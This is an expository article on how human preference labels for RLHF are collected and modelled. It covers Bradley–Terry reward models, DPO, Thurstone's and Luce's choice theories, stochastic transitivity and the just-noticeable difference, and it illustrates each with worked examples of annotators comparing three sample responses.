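# Indifference, Inconsistency and Intransitivity in Human Preference Data for AI Alignment

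## How preference labels are collected and used in training

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude first learn to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting system continues documents rather than answering questions, so developers train it further in stages called post-training. In one stage, people read two responses to the same prompt and mark which is better, and developers then adjust the model to write more of what people preferred. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

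Preference labels suit qualities that are hard to write down as a rule, such as whether an apology sounds sincere. People also find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives as one reason comparison data works so well. For mathematics and code, where a computer can verify the result, developers now also use reinforcement learning that needs no human judge.

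A preference label may not reflect a stable preference. An annotator (a person who judges model responses for a dataset) may find two responses equally good and pick one only because the interface requires a choice. The same annotator may pick the other one the next day. Some people also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Preference datasets usually record only which response was chosen in each pair.

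### From the annotation screen to a label

Suppose a user writes: "I have to tell my flatmate I'm moving out next month. How should I put it?" A language model can produce many reasonable responses to that prompt. Here are three, with names for later use:

- **Thorough** runs to about four hundred words. It covers when to raise the subject, the notice period, the deposit, the shared bills and finding a replacement, and ends with a script.
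- **Brief** offers one sentence to say ("I'm moving out at the end of next month and wanted you to hear it from me first") and advises saying it in person.
- **Warm** starts from how awkward this is between friends, and suggests mentioning something good about living together before giving the news.

An annotator sees the prompt and two of the responses, say Thorough and Brief, side by side. The prompt, the two responses and the annotator's answer make up a preference pair.

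The amount of work behind a preference label varies a good deal. A ChatGPT user who gets two candidate replies may click one in a few seconds. Annotators do much more for a dataset of 40,476 pairs from Nvidia, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) publishes their full instructions. They first check whether to skip the task, for instance because it asks for medical advice. They rate each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, and justify the helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. They then compare the two responses and explain the comparison in another sentence or two. They may search the web but not consult a chatbot. Three to five people do this for every pair.

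### Four label formats

The simplest format is the **forced choice**, in which the annotator must pick one response as better. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers had to choose the more helpful and honest of two responses. Lambert reproduces a forced choice from an early version of ChatGPT between two replies with nearly the same content, and notes how noisy such data can be.

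A **choice with a tie option** lets the annotator decline to name a winner. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators marked A, B or Tie on seven qualities, such as clarity and tone, before giving an overall preference and a confidence level of low, medium or high. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and could answer "first clip", "second clip", "equally good" or "unable to compare". The researchers recorded "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and discarded "unable to compare" answers. Later scales often merge these last two answers. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for example, the midpoint of the scale covers both responses that are about equal and annotators who are unsure.

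With **graded strength**, the annotator also marks how much better the preferred response is. Only a scale with an odd number of steps has a midpoint for ties. The 87 participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a five-step scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Nvidia's annotators used a six-step scale with no midpoint and could also reject both responses as invalid. Under their instructions, an annotator who considers the responses tied should slightly prefer the shorter one.

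Averaging still produces ties in Nvidia's data. Wang and colleagues keep the three annotations that agree most closely, average them and round to the nearest whole number. Two votes of "slightly better" for Thorough and one for Brief average to a third of a step, which rounds to zero. They released these pairs but left them out when training their reward models.

With **separate ratings**, annotators score each response on its own. Developers can turn these scores into pairs, for example by matching the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Some projects collect both ratings and comparisons. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators first score every response on requirements such as factual grounding and safety, then compare them side by side.

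Much of this detail disappears before training. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to keep only the direction of the preference, so pairs labelled "slightly better" and "much better" are both recorded as one "chosen" and one "rejected" response. Afsharrad and colleagues attribute this to the standard formula for reward models, which allows only two outcomes.

### From labels to scores

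That formula is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 and closely related to older psychological theories of choice. It gives each response a score, *r*, and ties the scores to a choice probability, meaning how often A would win if the same comparison took place many times:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the gap between two scores, which can be any number, into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%. If Thorough scores 1.1 more than Brief, the odds in its favour are e^1.1, or about 3 to 1, so its choice probability is 75%. A gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, because only the gaps matter.

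A reward model is the network that produces these scores. Developers usually make one by taking a language model and adding a small output layer that returns a single number for a prompt and response together. They then show it preference pairs and adjust its parameters to reduce the log loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss depends on the gap, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. The loss is 0.29 when the chosen response scores 1.1 higher, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 1.39 when the rejected response scores 1.1 higher. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.5 at a gap of zero and 0.25 at a gap of 1.1.

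If 75 of a hundred answers favoured Thorough over Brief, the average loss would be lowest at a score gap of log 3, or about 1.1, and the scores would reproduce the 75% choice probability. With only one answer, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap grows, whether the true probability was 51% or 99%.

Each pair of responses is usually labelled only once. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast reward modelling with public leaderboards, where visitors vote between chatbots. On one leaderboard, 130 chatbots took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. In reward modelling, a response is typically compared with only one other response, and only once. Even when a dataset has several labels per pair, researchers may use only one to match ordinary practice. *ResponseRank* (2025)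 used a dataset with four annotations per pair and drew one of the four at random for training.

The scores stay within bounds mostly because of the rest of the data. The network uses the same parameters to score every response, so if annotators sometimes favour long, detailed answers and sometimes short ones, it can't raise every winner's score very far. In effect, it estimates the probability that Thorough beats Brief from similar pairs. The quality of that estimate depends on whether the dataset contains enough of these pairs and whether the annotators' wavering shows up across them.

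Christiano and colleagues adjusted the Bradley–Terry formula to account for careless mistakes. Under the formula, the probability of an error approaches zero as the difference in reward between two options grows, but people still sometimes misread the screen or press the wrong key. The team therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

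### From scores to a language model

In the last step of RLHF, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the reference model, a frozen copy of an earlier version of the policy. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

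*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from a known result about this setup. The best policy gives each response its probability under the reference model, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The size of a reward gap therefore matters as well as its direction. With β at 0.1, a gap of 1.1 multiplies the odds of writing Thorough over Brief by e^11, or about 60,000, while half that gap multiplies them by about 245. The larger factor is less extreme than it sounds, because it builds up over hundreds of words. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. That is enough for picking the best of several drafts, but a policy trained against a penalty also depends on the size of the reward gaps.

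Rafailov and colleagues then run the result backwards. If rewards determine the best policy, a policy also implies rewards, and a developer can read them off:

implicit reward = β log [π(response) / π_ref(response)]

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to the response and π_ref the probability under the reference model. A further term depends only on the prompt, and it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting the implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

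loss = −log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

With DPO, developers train the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO still assumes the same model of human choice as reinforcement learning with a reward model, and information missing from the labels is unavailable to both methods.

### One label, several states of mind

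An annotator might firmly prefer Thorough to Brief and say so every time. On a forced-choice screen, this person picks Thorough, and the dataset gains one record with Thorough chosen and Brief rejected. Three annotators with less settled preferences could each produce the same record.

The extra detail in Thorough is worth about as much as the time it takes to read, so the two responses are nearly tied, and the annotator picks Thorough only because the screen requires a winner. Near-ties like this are common even when the texts clearly differ. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* screened its pairs for substantial differences in content, and participants still judged 148 of 821 to be about the same.

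An annotator might pick the thorough response on Monday and the brief one on Tuesday. In one study, ten participants saw some of their pairs again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They favoured the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The sample was small, but because of this result the researchers kept only the 291 pairs in which one response was judged "much better" for their reward model.

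The last annotator's preferences are circular. They prefer Thorough to Brief because Thorough deals with the deposit, Brief to Warm because Brief supplies words the user can say, and Warm to Thorough because Thorough reads like a contract. Each choice may be firm, but the dataset will usually contain only one of them. Nvidia's annotators compared two responses per prompt, and a circle requires at least three. OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, saw four to nine responses per prompt, but they had to rank them, and a ranking cannot represent circular preferences.

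All four annotators therefore have the same effect on training. If the reward model starts with equal scores for Thorough and Brief, the loss is 0.69 and the gradient raising Thorough's score relative to Brief's has a magnitude of 0.5, whoever gave the answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) objects on principle to treating answers alike in this way. It places annotators' answers on a spectrum from no real opinion to genuine preference, and argues that developers should find out where an answer lies before deciding how to combine it with others.

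If the screen had a tie button, the annotator who can hardly tell the responses apart could press it. Under Nvidia's rule, the same annotator would mark Brief as slightly better because it is shorter, which would reverse the label even though their opinion hadn't changed. The other two annotators would seem to have a clear preference on any screen that shows one pair once. Detecting the change of mind requires showing the same pair again, and detecting the circular preferences requires showing all three pairs.

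## Choice probabilities in Thurstone's and Luce's models

An annotator who picks Thorough on Monday and Brief on Tuesday has a choice probability, such as 75% in favour of Thorough, rather than a single answer that a dataset could record. Psychology has two classic accounts of where these probabilities come from. Louis L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 that a person's impression of an item varies from one look to the next. In 1959, R. Duncan Luce started from a rule about how choice probabilities should relate to one another, which implies the Bradley–Terry formula.

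### Thurstone's fluctuating impressions

Thurstone wanted to measure things that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. A judge who compares the same two specimens many times does not always give the same answer. From this Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, inferred that the impression a specimen makes on the judge is not fixed. Applied to two responses A and B, the account runs as follows:

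1. On each reading, A makes some impression of quality on the annotator. Over many readings these impressions form a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A.
2. B does the same, with mean μ_B and standard deviation σ_B.
3. The annotator picks whichever response makes the better impression on that occasion.
4. The difference between the two impressions also follows a bell curve, centred on μ_A − μ_B. The choice probability is the share of this curve that lies above zero.

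As a formula, with *r* for the correlation between the two impressions:

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B) )

Φ(z) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z. Here σ is a standard deviation, not the function σ(z) in the Bradley–Terry formula.

Impressions vary more for some items than for others. Thurstone's example in *Psychophysical Analysis* is a beautiful but unusual handwriting, or one in German script, which judges would place less consistently than ordinary handwriting. Warm might be like this, seeming kind on one reading and cloying on the next. The correlation *r* is positive when a judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, and it can be negative when a very fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse.

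The full formula has too many unknowns to use, since every pair could have its own correlation. If all pairs share one correlation, at least five items are necessary, because only then do the pairs (ten) outnumber the unknowns (nine). Thurstone therefore listed five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. The simplest, Case V, assumes that impressions of different items are uncorrelated and equally variable:

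P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / (√2 σ) )

Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling". Case V also allows no "equal" answers, so even a tiny difference between impressions produces a choice. Other models drop this assumption by including a threshold below which a person notices no difference.

In its basic form, the law describes one judge who repeats each comparison many times. Preference datasets look more like Thurstone's Case II, in which many judges make each comparison once and the spread of opinion across people replaces the fluctuation within one person. Thurstone considered this substitution safe as long as the group is not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features. The group is split in this way if half the annotators always favour long answers and the other half always favour short ones, and a 50% choice probability then does not mean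 that any annotator is undecided.

### Luce's choice axiom

Luce made no assumption about impressions. His axiom concerns choices from sets of any size, and Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, write it as

p(a, A) = p(a, B) × p(B, A)

Here A is the full set of options, B is a subset of A, and *a* is an option in B. The probability of choosing *a* from A equals the probability that the choice from A falls in B, times the probability of choosing *a* when only B is offered.

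Suppose an annotator sees Thorough, Brief and Warm together and picks them 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. The annotator therefore picks either Thorough or Brief 80% of the time. If p is the probability of picking Thorough when only Thorough and Brief are shown, the axiom gives 60% = p × 80%, so p is 75%.

The same step works for any pair. Let *v* be each option's probability of being the choice from the full set, and assume that none of these is zero. Then

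P(A over B) = v_A / (v_A + v_B)

If we write each *v* as e^r and divide the numerator and denominator by e^(r_A), this becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), which is the Bradley–Terry model. A reward model's score is therefore the logarithm of one of Luce's values.

Under the axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. For example, the odds of choosing Thorough over Brief are 3 to 1 whether or not Warm is also shown. Luce later called the axiom "a canon of probabilistic rationality" because it resembles the principle that adding an unwanted option should not change which of the others a person picks.

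Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that when some probabilities can be zero, a person who satisfies the axiom behaves as if choosing in two stages. They keep only the options that are best according to a fixed ranking, then pick among these at random with Luce's weights. The weights need not be equal or reflect quality. An annotator who finds Thorough and Brief equally good, but tends to click the longer text, could pick Thorough 75% of the time. A reward model trained on those choices would learn a reward gap of 1.1 between two responses that the annotator considers tied.

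### When the two accounts coincide

For pairs, Thurstone's Case V and Luce's axiom give nearly the same predictions, as Luce showed with a table in 1959. *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment...* (Yellott, 1977) explains how closely the two are related. In Thurstone's account, a choice between two items depends only on the difference between their impressions. If the impressions are independent, this account matches Luce's for pairs exactly when the difference follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal. Adams and Messick proved this in 1957.

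Holman and Marley then showed that differences between impressions are logistic if the impressions follow a double exponential distribution, which has a longer tail on the high side. With this distribution, Thurstone's model agrees with Luce's axiom for choices from sets of any size.

Yellott showed that noise distributions other than the double exponential can also make Thurstone's model match Luce's for choices between two items, although these alternatives are odd. Once people also choose among three items, only the double exponential works. So even if pairwise labels fit Bradley–Terry perfectly, we could not tell what kind of noise produced them.

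Yellott also derived the double exponential from the requirement that choice probabilities stay the same when every option is copied the same number of times. For example, someone choosing among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk should have the same probability of choosing coffee when there are ten identical copies of each drink. With normally distributed impressions, this probability changes, because the best of ten impressions varies less than a single impression, so the favourite drink is chosen more often. With double exponential impressions, having ten copies raises the best impression of every drink by the same amount without changing its variability.

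Inverting each model's formula converts a choice probability into a gap in value. Under Thurstone's Case V, a 75% choice probability corresponds to a gap of 0.95σ, because Φ(0.674) = 0.75 and 0.674 × √2 ≈ 0.95. Under Luce's model, it corresponds to a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10, the same as under Bradley–Terry.

| Choice probability | Gap under Thurstone's Case V | Gap under Luce's model |
|---|---|---|
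| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.36σ | 0.41 |
| 75% | 0.95σ | 1.10 |
| 90% | 1.81σ | 2.20 |
| 99% | 3.29σ | 4.60 |

The two columns use different units. The double exponential noise behind Luce's model has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so a gap of 1.10 is 0.86 standard deviations. If the scales are adjusted so that the two models agree at 75%, their predictions stay close until the choices become lopsided. Where Case V predicts 99%, Luce's model predicts about 98%, so the less preferred option is chosen roughly twice as often. Detecting this difference would take several hundred judgments of the same pair, and preference datasets usually have one, so the choice between the normal and the logistic curve matters little in practice. Both models also assume that the noise is the same for every pair, which matters more than the choice of curve.

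### Reward in units of noise

Case V determines the gap between two responses only as a multiple of σ, because doubling every mean and standard deviation would not change any choice probability. Thurstone recognized that the scale has no absolute unit and proposed using the variability of one chosen item as its unit.

Reward models also confound the scale of rewards with the randomness of people's choices. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) writes the Bradley–Terry model with an explicit temperature, a number that grows with the randomness of a person's choices, and shows that multiplying the reward weights and the temperature by the same constant leaves every choice probability unchanged. The usual training loss implicitly fixes the temperature at 1, so any change in the annotators' consistency shows up as a change in the scores.

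Suppose two groups of annotators agree on how much better Thorough is than Brief, but one group works late at night and its impressions fluctuate twice as much. The alert group picks Thorough 75% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 1.10. The tired group picks it 63% of the time, which gives a gap of 0.55. Both sets of scores rank Thorough higher, but policy training also depends on the size of the gap. A policy trained on the tired group's choices therefore stays closer to the reference model, even though both groups value the two responses alike.

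DPO has the same problem in another place. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that the β in the DPO loss combines two quantities:

β = λ / s

Here λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and *s* is the scale of the annotators' noise. A developer who switches to annotators who are twice as noisy would have to halve β to keep the same trade-off between reward and drift. Developers who tune β by trial and error may be making this correction without knowing it.

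A single adjustment of β works only if the noise is uniform. Some researchers instead return to Thurstone's earlier cases and estimate a separate variability for each item. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fits a mean and a variance to each outcome that AI systems compare. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models human preference data with a network that gives each response a reward and a standard deviation. It confirms that comparisons alone cannot determine the overall level of the rewards or the common scale of reward and noise.

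Noise can also differ between people, and its form matters as well as its amount. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes two ways earlier work models an unreliable annotator. The first multiplies every score gap by a number specific to the annotator, which is close to zero if their answers carry little information and negative if they systematically answer backwards. The second gives each annotator a fixed probability of reporting the wrong answer, however obvious the right one is.

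The two kinds of noise affect rewards differently. Doubling the noise halves every gap, so 1.10 becomes 0.55 and 4.60 becomes 2.30. If half of all answers are instead coin flips, a 75% choice becomes 62.5%, which reduces the gap from 1.10 to 0.51, and a 99% choice becomes 74.5%, which reduces the gap from 4.60 to 1.07. Random clicking therefore shrinks the largest gaps by the greatest proportion, and no single change to β can undo it. Christiano and colleagues addressed this second kind of noise by building a 10% chance of a random answer into their model.

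### Transitivity when choices vary

If a person always prefers A to B and B to C, transitivity requires that they prefer A to C. When choices vary, it is less obvious what to require. Researchers use three conditions, which He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, define precisely. Each applies when A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time:

- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** A beats C at least half the time.
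- **Moderate stochastic transitivity:** A beats C more often than the smaller of the two other probabilities, or all three are equal.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** A beats C at least as often as the larger of the two, and strictly more often if both are above one half.

Suppose annotators pick Thorough over Brief 75% of the time and Brief over Warm 60% of the time. The conditions then limit how often they can pick Thorough over Warm:

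| Condition | Thorough over Warm | Models that imply it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | at least 50% | value difference divided by any measure of difficulty |
| Moderate | above 60% | Thurstone's law with unequal or correlated fluctuations |
| Strong | above 75% | Thurstone's Case V; Luce's model and Bradley–Terry |

Case V and Bradley–Terry satisfy the strong condition because gaps add up. The gap between Thorough and Warm is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is larger than either. Both models also predict how often Thorough should beat Warm. Under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply, so the odds are 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, which is a probability of 82%. Case V also gives 82%.

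Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives a counterexample to strong transitivity, although the term did not exist yet. Two handwriting specimens have the same average excellence, but judges agree closely about one and vary widely about the other. When judges compare the two, each wins half the time. Against a poorer specimen, the consistent one wins perhaps 90 or 95% of the time and the ambiguous one only 70 or 80%. Strong transitivity would require both to beat the poorer specimen equally often.

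The most general form of random utility does not guarantee even the weak condition. He and Natenzon give an example based on the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. Suppose a third of annotators rank Thorough over Brief over Warm, a third rank Brief over Warm over Thorough, and a third rank Warm over Thorough over Brief. Each annotator is consistent, yet the group prefers Thorough to Brief, Brief to Warm, and Warm to Thorough, each by two to one. A circle in pooled data is therefore weak evidence that any individual's preferences are circular.

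Strong transitivity holds in Case V and Bradley–Terry but not in all random utility models, as the Condorcet example and Thurstone's handwriting specimens show. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats it as a property of all of them. The paper examines choices made by language models, including those of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, and finds more large violations of strong transitivity than noise around a single ranking would produce. These violations count against Case V and Bradley–Terry, but they are compatible with fluctuating values whose noise differs from item to item or is correlated between items.

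### Similar responses are easier to compare

Strong transitivity fails most predictably when some options resemble each other. In an example that Luce and Suppes credit to the statistician L. J. Savage, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner then brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child immediately picks it over the first bicycle but still can't decide between it and the pony. Strong transitivity would require the child to be at least as likely to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony as over the first bicycle.

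Experiments show that people identify the better of two options more often when the options are otherwise similar. In 1969 Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area, and He and Natenzon reproduce three of the rectangles. Two have equal areas but different shapes, and inmates who compared them chose each one half the time. The third is slightly larger. Inmates picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. This is strong evidence because the difference in area was the same in both comparisons, and area, unlike the quality of a response, has a correct value.

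Choices based on taste show the same pattern. Soltani, De Martino and Camerer adjusted two simple lotteries, one risky and one safe, until each of 21 Caltech students chose between them about equally often. When a third lottery was plainly better than the safe one, students chose it over the safe one 95% of the time, but over the risky one only 78% of the time. A 1992 review of earlier experiments, also cited by He and Natenzon, found that strong transitivity often fails while the moderate condition usually holds.

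The moderate utility model, which Henry Halff proposed in 1976, accounts for these results by adding a distance to the formula:

P(A over B) = F( (u_A − u_B) / d(A, B) )

Here *u* is the value of each option, *d* measures how different the two options are, and F is an increasing curve such as Φ or the logistic function. For the same difference in value, a larger *d* brings the choice probability closer to 50%. If *d* is the same for every pair and F is the logistic function, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

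The distance must obey the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus that from B to C. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) puts this in terms of difficulty. If A is easy to compare with B, and B with C, then A and C cannot be arbitrarily hard to compare. He and Natenzon prove that choice probabilities fit the model if and only if they satisfy moderate transitivity. The model implies moderate transitivity because the value differences add up from A to C, while the distance from A to C is at most the sum of the other two distances, so the ratio for A and C cannot fall below the smaller of the other two ratios.

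Restle and Tversky's theory of elimination by aspects is a special case and suggests why distance matters. In this theory, people ignore the features two options share and choose based on those that only one option has. Suppose Thorough+ is a second draft of Thorough that adds one useful line about forwarding post. People would always choose Thorough+ over Thorough, because that line is the only difference between them. But it is only one of many differences between Thorough+ and Brief. If Thorough+ has six features that Brief lacks, Brief has five that Thorough+ lacks, and all eleven matter equally, people would choose Thorough+ only 6 times in 11.

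The moderate utility formula gives a less extreme version. Suppose the extra line is worth 0.3, Thorough and Brief have equal value, and F is the logistic function. The distance between the two drafts is 0.1, and the distance from Brief to each of them is 1.

| Comparison | Value difference | Distance | Choice probability | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough+ over Thorough | 0.3 | 0.1 | 95% | 81% |
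| Thorough over Brief | 0 | 1 | 50% | 36% |
| Thorough+ over Brief | 0.3 | 1 | 57% | 71% |

The last column shows the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit the three choice probabilities when annotators judge each pair equally often. No set of scores can reproduce all three probabilities, because if Thorough and Brief are even, Thorough+ must beat Brief 95% of the time, just as it beats Thorough. The best-fitting scores get every comparison wrong. Annotators are evenly split between Thorough and Brief, but Thorough scores lower because it lost so often to its improved version. The scores also exaggerate the advantage of Thorough+ over Brief.

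If Bradley–Terry were fitted to one pair at a time, it would give a reward gap of 3.0 between the two drafts and 0.3 between Thorough+ and Brief, although the difference in value is the same. A preference dataset with many near-identical pairs could therefore lead a reward model to give small edits far too much weight. How often this happens depends on where the responses come from. Two samples from the same model may share most of their content, as in the early ChatGPT comparison that Lambert reproduces, while responses from different models are likely to differ more.

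Similarity between options causes a further problem when people choose among more than two. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) recall an objection that Gérard Debreu raised against Luce's model in 1960. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to choose either option from any pair of a yellow bus, a red bus and a train. The choice axiom implies that the traveller will take the train a third of the time when all three are available. But someone torn between bus and train would presumably still take the train about half the time and split the rest between the buses. Yellott's coffee and tea example avoids this problem only because it duplicates every option the same number of times. The objection applies to any dataset in which annotators pick the best of several responses and two of them are nearly the same.

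The moderate condition is more useful for prediction than the weak one. If A beats B and B beats C 95% of the time each, weak transitivity allows A to beat C only 51% of the time, while moderate transitivity requires at least 95%. The difference grows quickly with the number of options. Pairs can be ranked by how often the preferred option wins. The moderate condition allows two thirds of the rankings that the weak condition allows when there are three options, but less than a seventeenth when there are five.

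Applying the model to preference data would take more information than most datasets contain. He and Natenzon show that choice probabilities determine the order of the values and, in some cases, which of two distances is larger, but not the size of any value or distance. Even these comparisons require reliable choice probabilities for all three pairs among three responses. With two responses per prompt and one label per pair, a developer would have to estimate the distance from the texts themselves, for instance from how much wording they share, and then test whether that estimate predicts how consistently annotators choose.

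## The smallest quality difference an annotator can detect

Thurstone's and Luce's models assign a choice probability to any gap in value, however small. Preference datasets contain many small gaps, and annotators may not detect all of them. Psychologists have studied how small a difference people can detect since the nineteenth century, at first with weights and line lengths.

### The just-noticeable difference

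Suppose a person repeatedly compares a 100-gram weight with slightly heavier ones, and says each time which is heavier. The **psychometric function** is the curve that shows how often they pick the heavier weight at each difference in weight. It starts at 50%, where the weights are equal and the person can only guess, and rises towards 100%. The **just-noticeable difference** (JND) is the difference at which the curve reaches a set rate, commonly 75%.

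The rate of correct judgments used to define the just-noticeable difference (JND) is a convention. Any rate between 50% and 100% would do, and a lower rate gives a smaller JND. *The Fechnerian Idea* (Dzhafarov and Colonius, 2011) treats the JND as a convenient summary of how people respond rather than the point where perception begins.

**Weber's law** holds that the JND is a constant fraction of the starting amount. If someone can just tell 102 grams from 100, they need 204 grams to notice a difference from 200. Gustav Fechner used small differences like these to measure large ones. With a JND of 2%, going from 100 grams to 200 takes 35 JNDs, and going from 200 to 400 takes another 35. Both doublings should therefore feel equally large, and the perceived difference between any two weights should grow with the logarithm of their ratio. Dzhafarov and Colonius consider adding up small differences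 to be Fechner's lasting idea, more important than the logarithm or the JND.

The Bradley–Terry model's psychometric function is the logistic curve. Its 75% JND is a score gap of 1.10, whether the two responses are both excellent or both poor. JNDs can therefore be added as equal units, as Fechner wanted, so a gap of 2.20 is two JNDs.

### Luce's semiorder

In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, Luce (1956) proposed a theory of limited discrimination that uses no probabilities. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes its best-known example. Someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. We prepare 401 cups, starting at one cube and adding a hundredth of a cube each time until the last cup holds five. The person can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so they are indifferent between them. If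 indifference were transitive, they would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but they prefer the first.

Luce's solution is to let a person prefer A to B only if A is better by more than a fixed threshold, δ:

A beats B if and only if u(A) > u(B) + δ

Here *u* is the value of each option. An ordering of this kind is called a **semiorder**. Suppose the threshold is 1 and three drafts of Thorough have values of 0, 0.6 and 1.2. An annotator can't separate the first draft from the second, or the second from the third, but prefers the third to the first, so indifference isn't transitive. Preference is still transitive, because if an annotator prefers A to B and B to C, A's value exceeds C's by more than two thresholds. A semiorder therefore can't contain a cycle of preferences.

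Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later reduced the definition to three conditions, which mention only who beats whom:

- No option beats itself.
- If A beats B and C beats D, then A beats D or C beats B.
- If A beats B and B beats C, then any other option D either loses to A or beats C.

A threshold rule satisfies the three conditions. In the second, whichever of A and C has the higher value exceeds both B and D by more than the threshold. In the third, A and C are more than two thresholds apart, so D cannot lie within one threshold of both. Scott and Suppes also proved the converse. If comparisons among a finite set of options meet the three conditions, there are values *u* that reproduce them with a single constant threshold.

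A developer who takes the tie label "about the same" to mean "equal in quality" would have to give all three drafts the same score, even though the annotator preferred the third to the first.

### Whether every real difference shows up eventually

The semiorder and the psychometric function define "cannot tell apart" differently. If annotators' impressions fluctuate continuously, as in Thurstone's Case V, the better response wins slightly more than half the time however small its advantage, and the difference will show up with enough judgments. If annotators have a strict threshold and guess when the difference is below it, the split stays at 50% no matter how many people judge the pair.

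Fechner held both views in the same book. According to Dzhafarov and Colonius, he believed that two stimuli feel exactly the same if their effects in the body are close enough. But his main method of measurement assumed that even the slightest change in a stimulus changes the probability of the answer.

Horan (2018), in *Threshold Luce Rules*, combines Luce's two theories, because each has a weakness that the other can repair. The semiorder leaves open what a person picks when two options lie within the threshold. The choice rule of 1959 covers those cases but gives every option some chance of winning, so an annotator would occasionally prefer a page of random characters to Thorough. Horan's model has two stages:

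1. The annotator gives each response a range of possible values and drops any response whose range lies entirely below that of another.
2. The annotator picks among the remaining responses with probabilities proportional to their values, as in Luce's later rule.

The value used in the second stage must lie within the response's range, and responses with higher values have higher ranges. Suppose Thorough has a value of 10, Brief has 4, and a third response, Curt ("Just tell them"), has 1. Each range runs from the response's value to nine times that value. Brief's range of 4 to 36 overlaps with Curt's range of 1 to 9, so Curt can win against Brief, and does so 1 time in 5. Thorough's range starts at 10, above the top of Curt's, so Curt never wins against Thorough. If the annotator sees all three, Thorough eliminates Curt, and the annotator then chooses Thorough 71% of the time and Brief 29%.

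In this version of the model, one response always beats another if its value is more than nine times as high, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score gap of 2.2. The table compares the three accounts. For the strict threshold, the limit is also 2.2, and the choice is a coin flip when the gap is smaller.

| Score gap | Continuous noise (Bradley–Terry) | Strict threshold | Horan's model |
|---|---|---|---|
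| 0.08 | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.41 | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| 1.10 | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 3.00 | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Horan proves that choice probabilities fit the general model exactly when they meet two conditions from Luce's 1959 book. One is the choice axiom in its original form, which has a separate clause for options that never win. The other is a form of transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, and one of those wins is certain, then A is certain to beat C. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also found a two-stage rule, but their first stage uses an ordinary ranking, in which ties are transitive, whereas Horan's uses a semiorder.

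It would be hard to confirm from real labels that these wins are certain, because annotators make careless mistakes. A few wins for Curt over Thorough could come from such mistakes or from a very small but real probability of choosing Curt.

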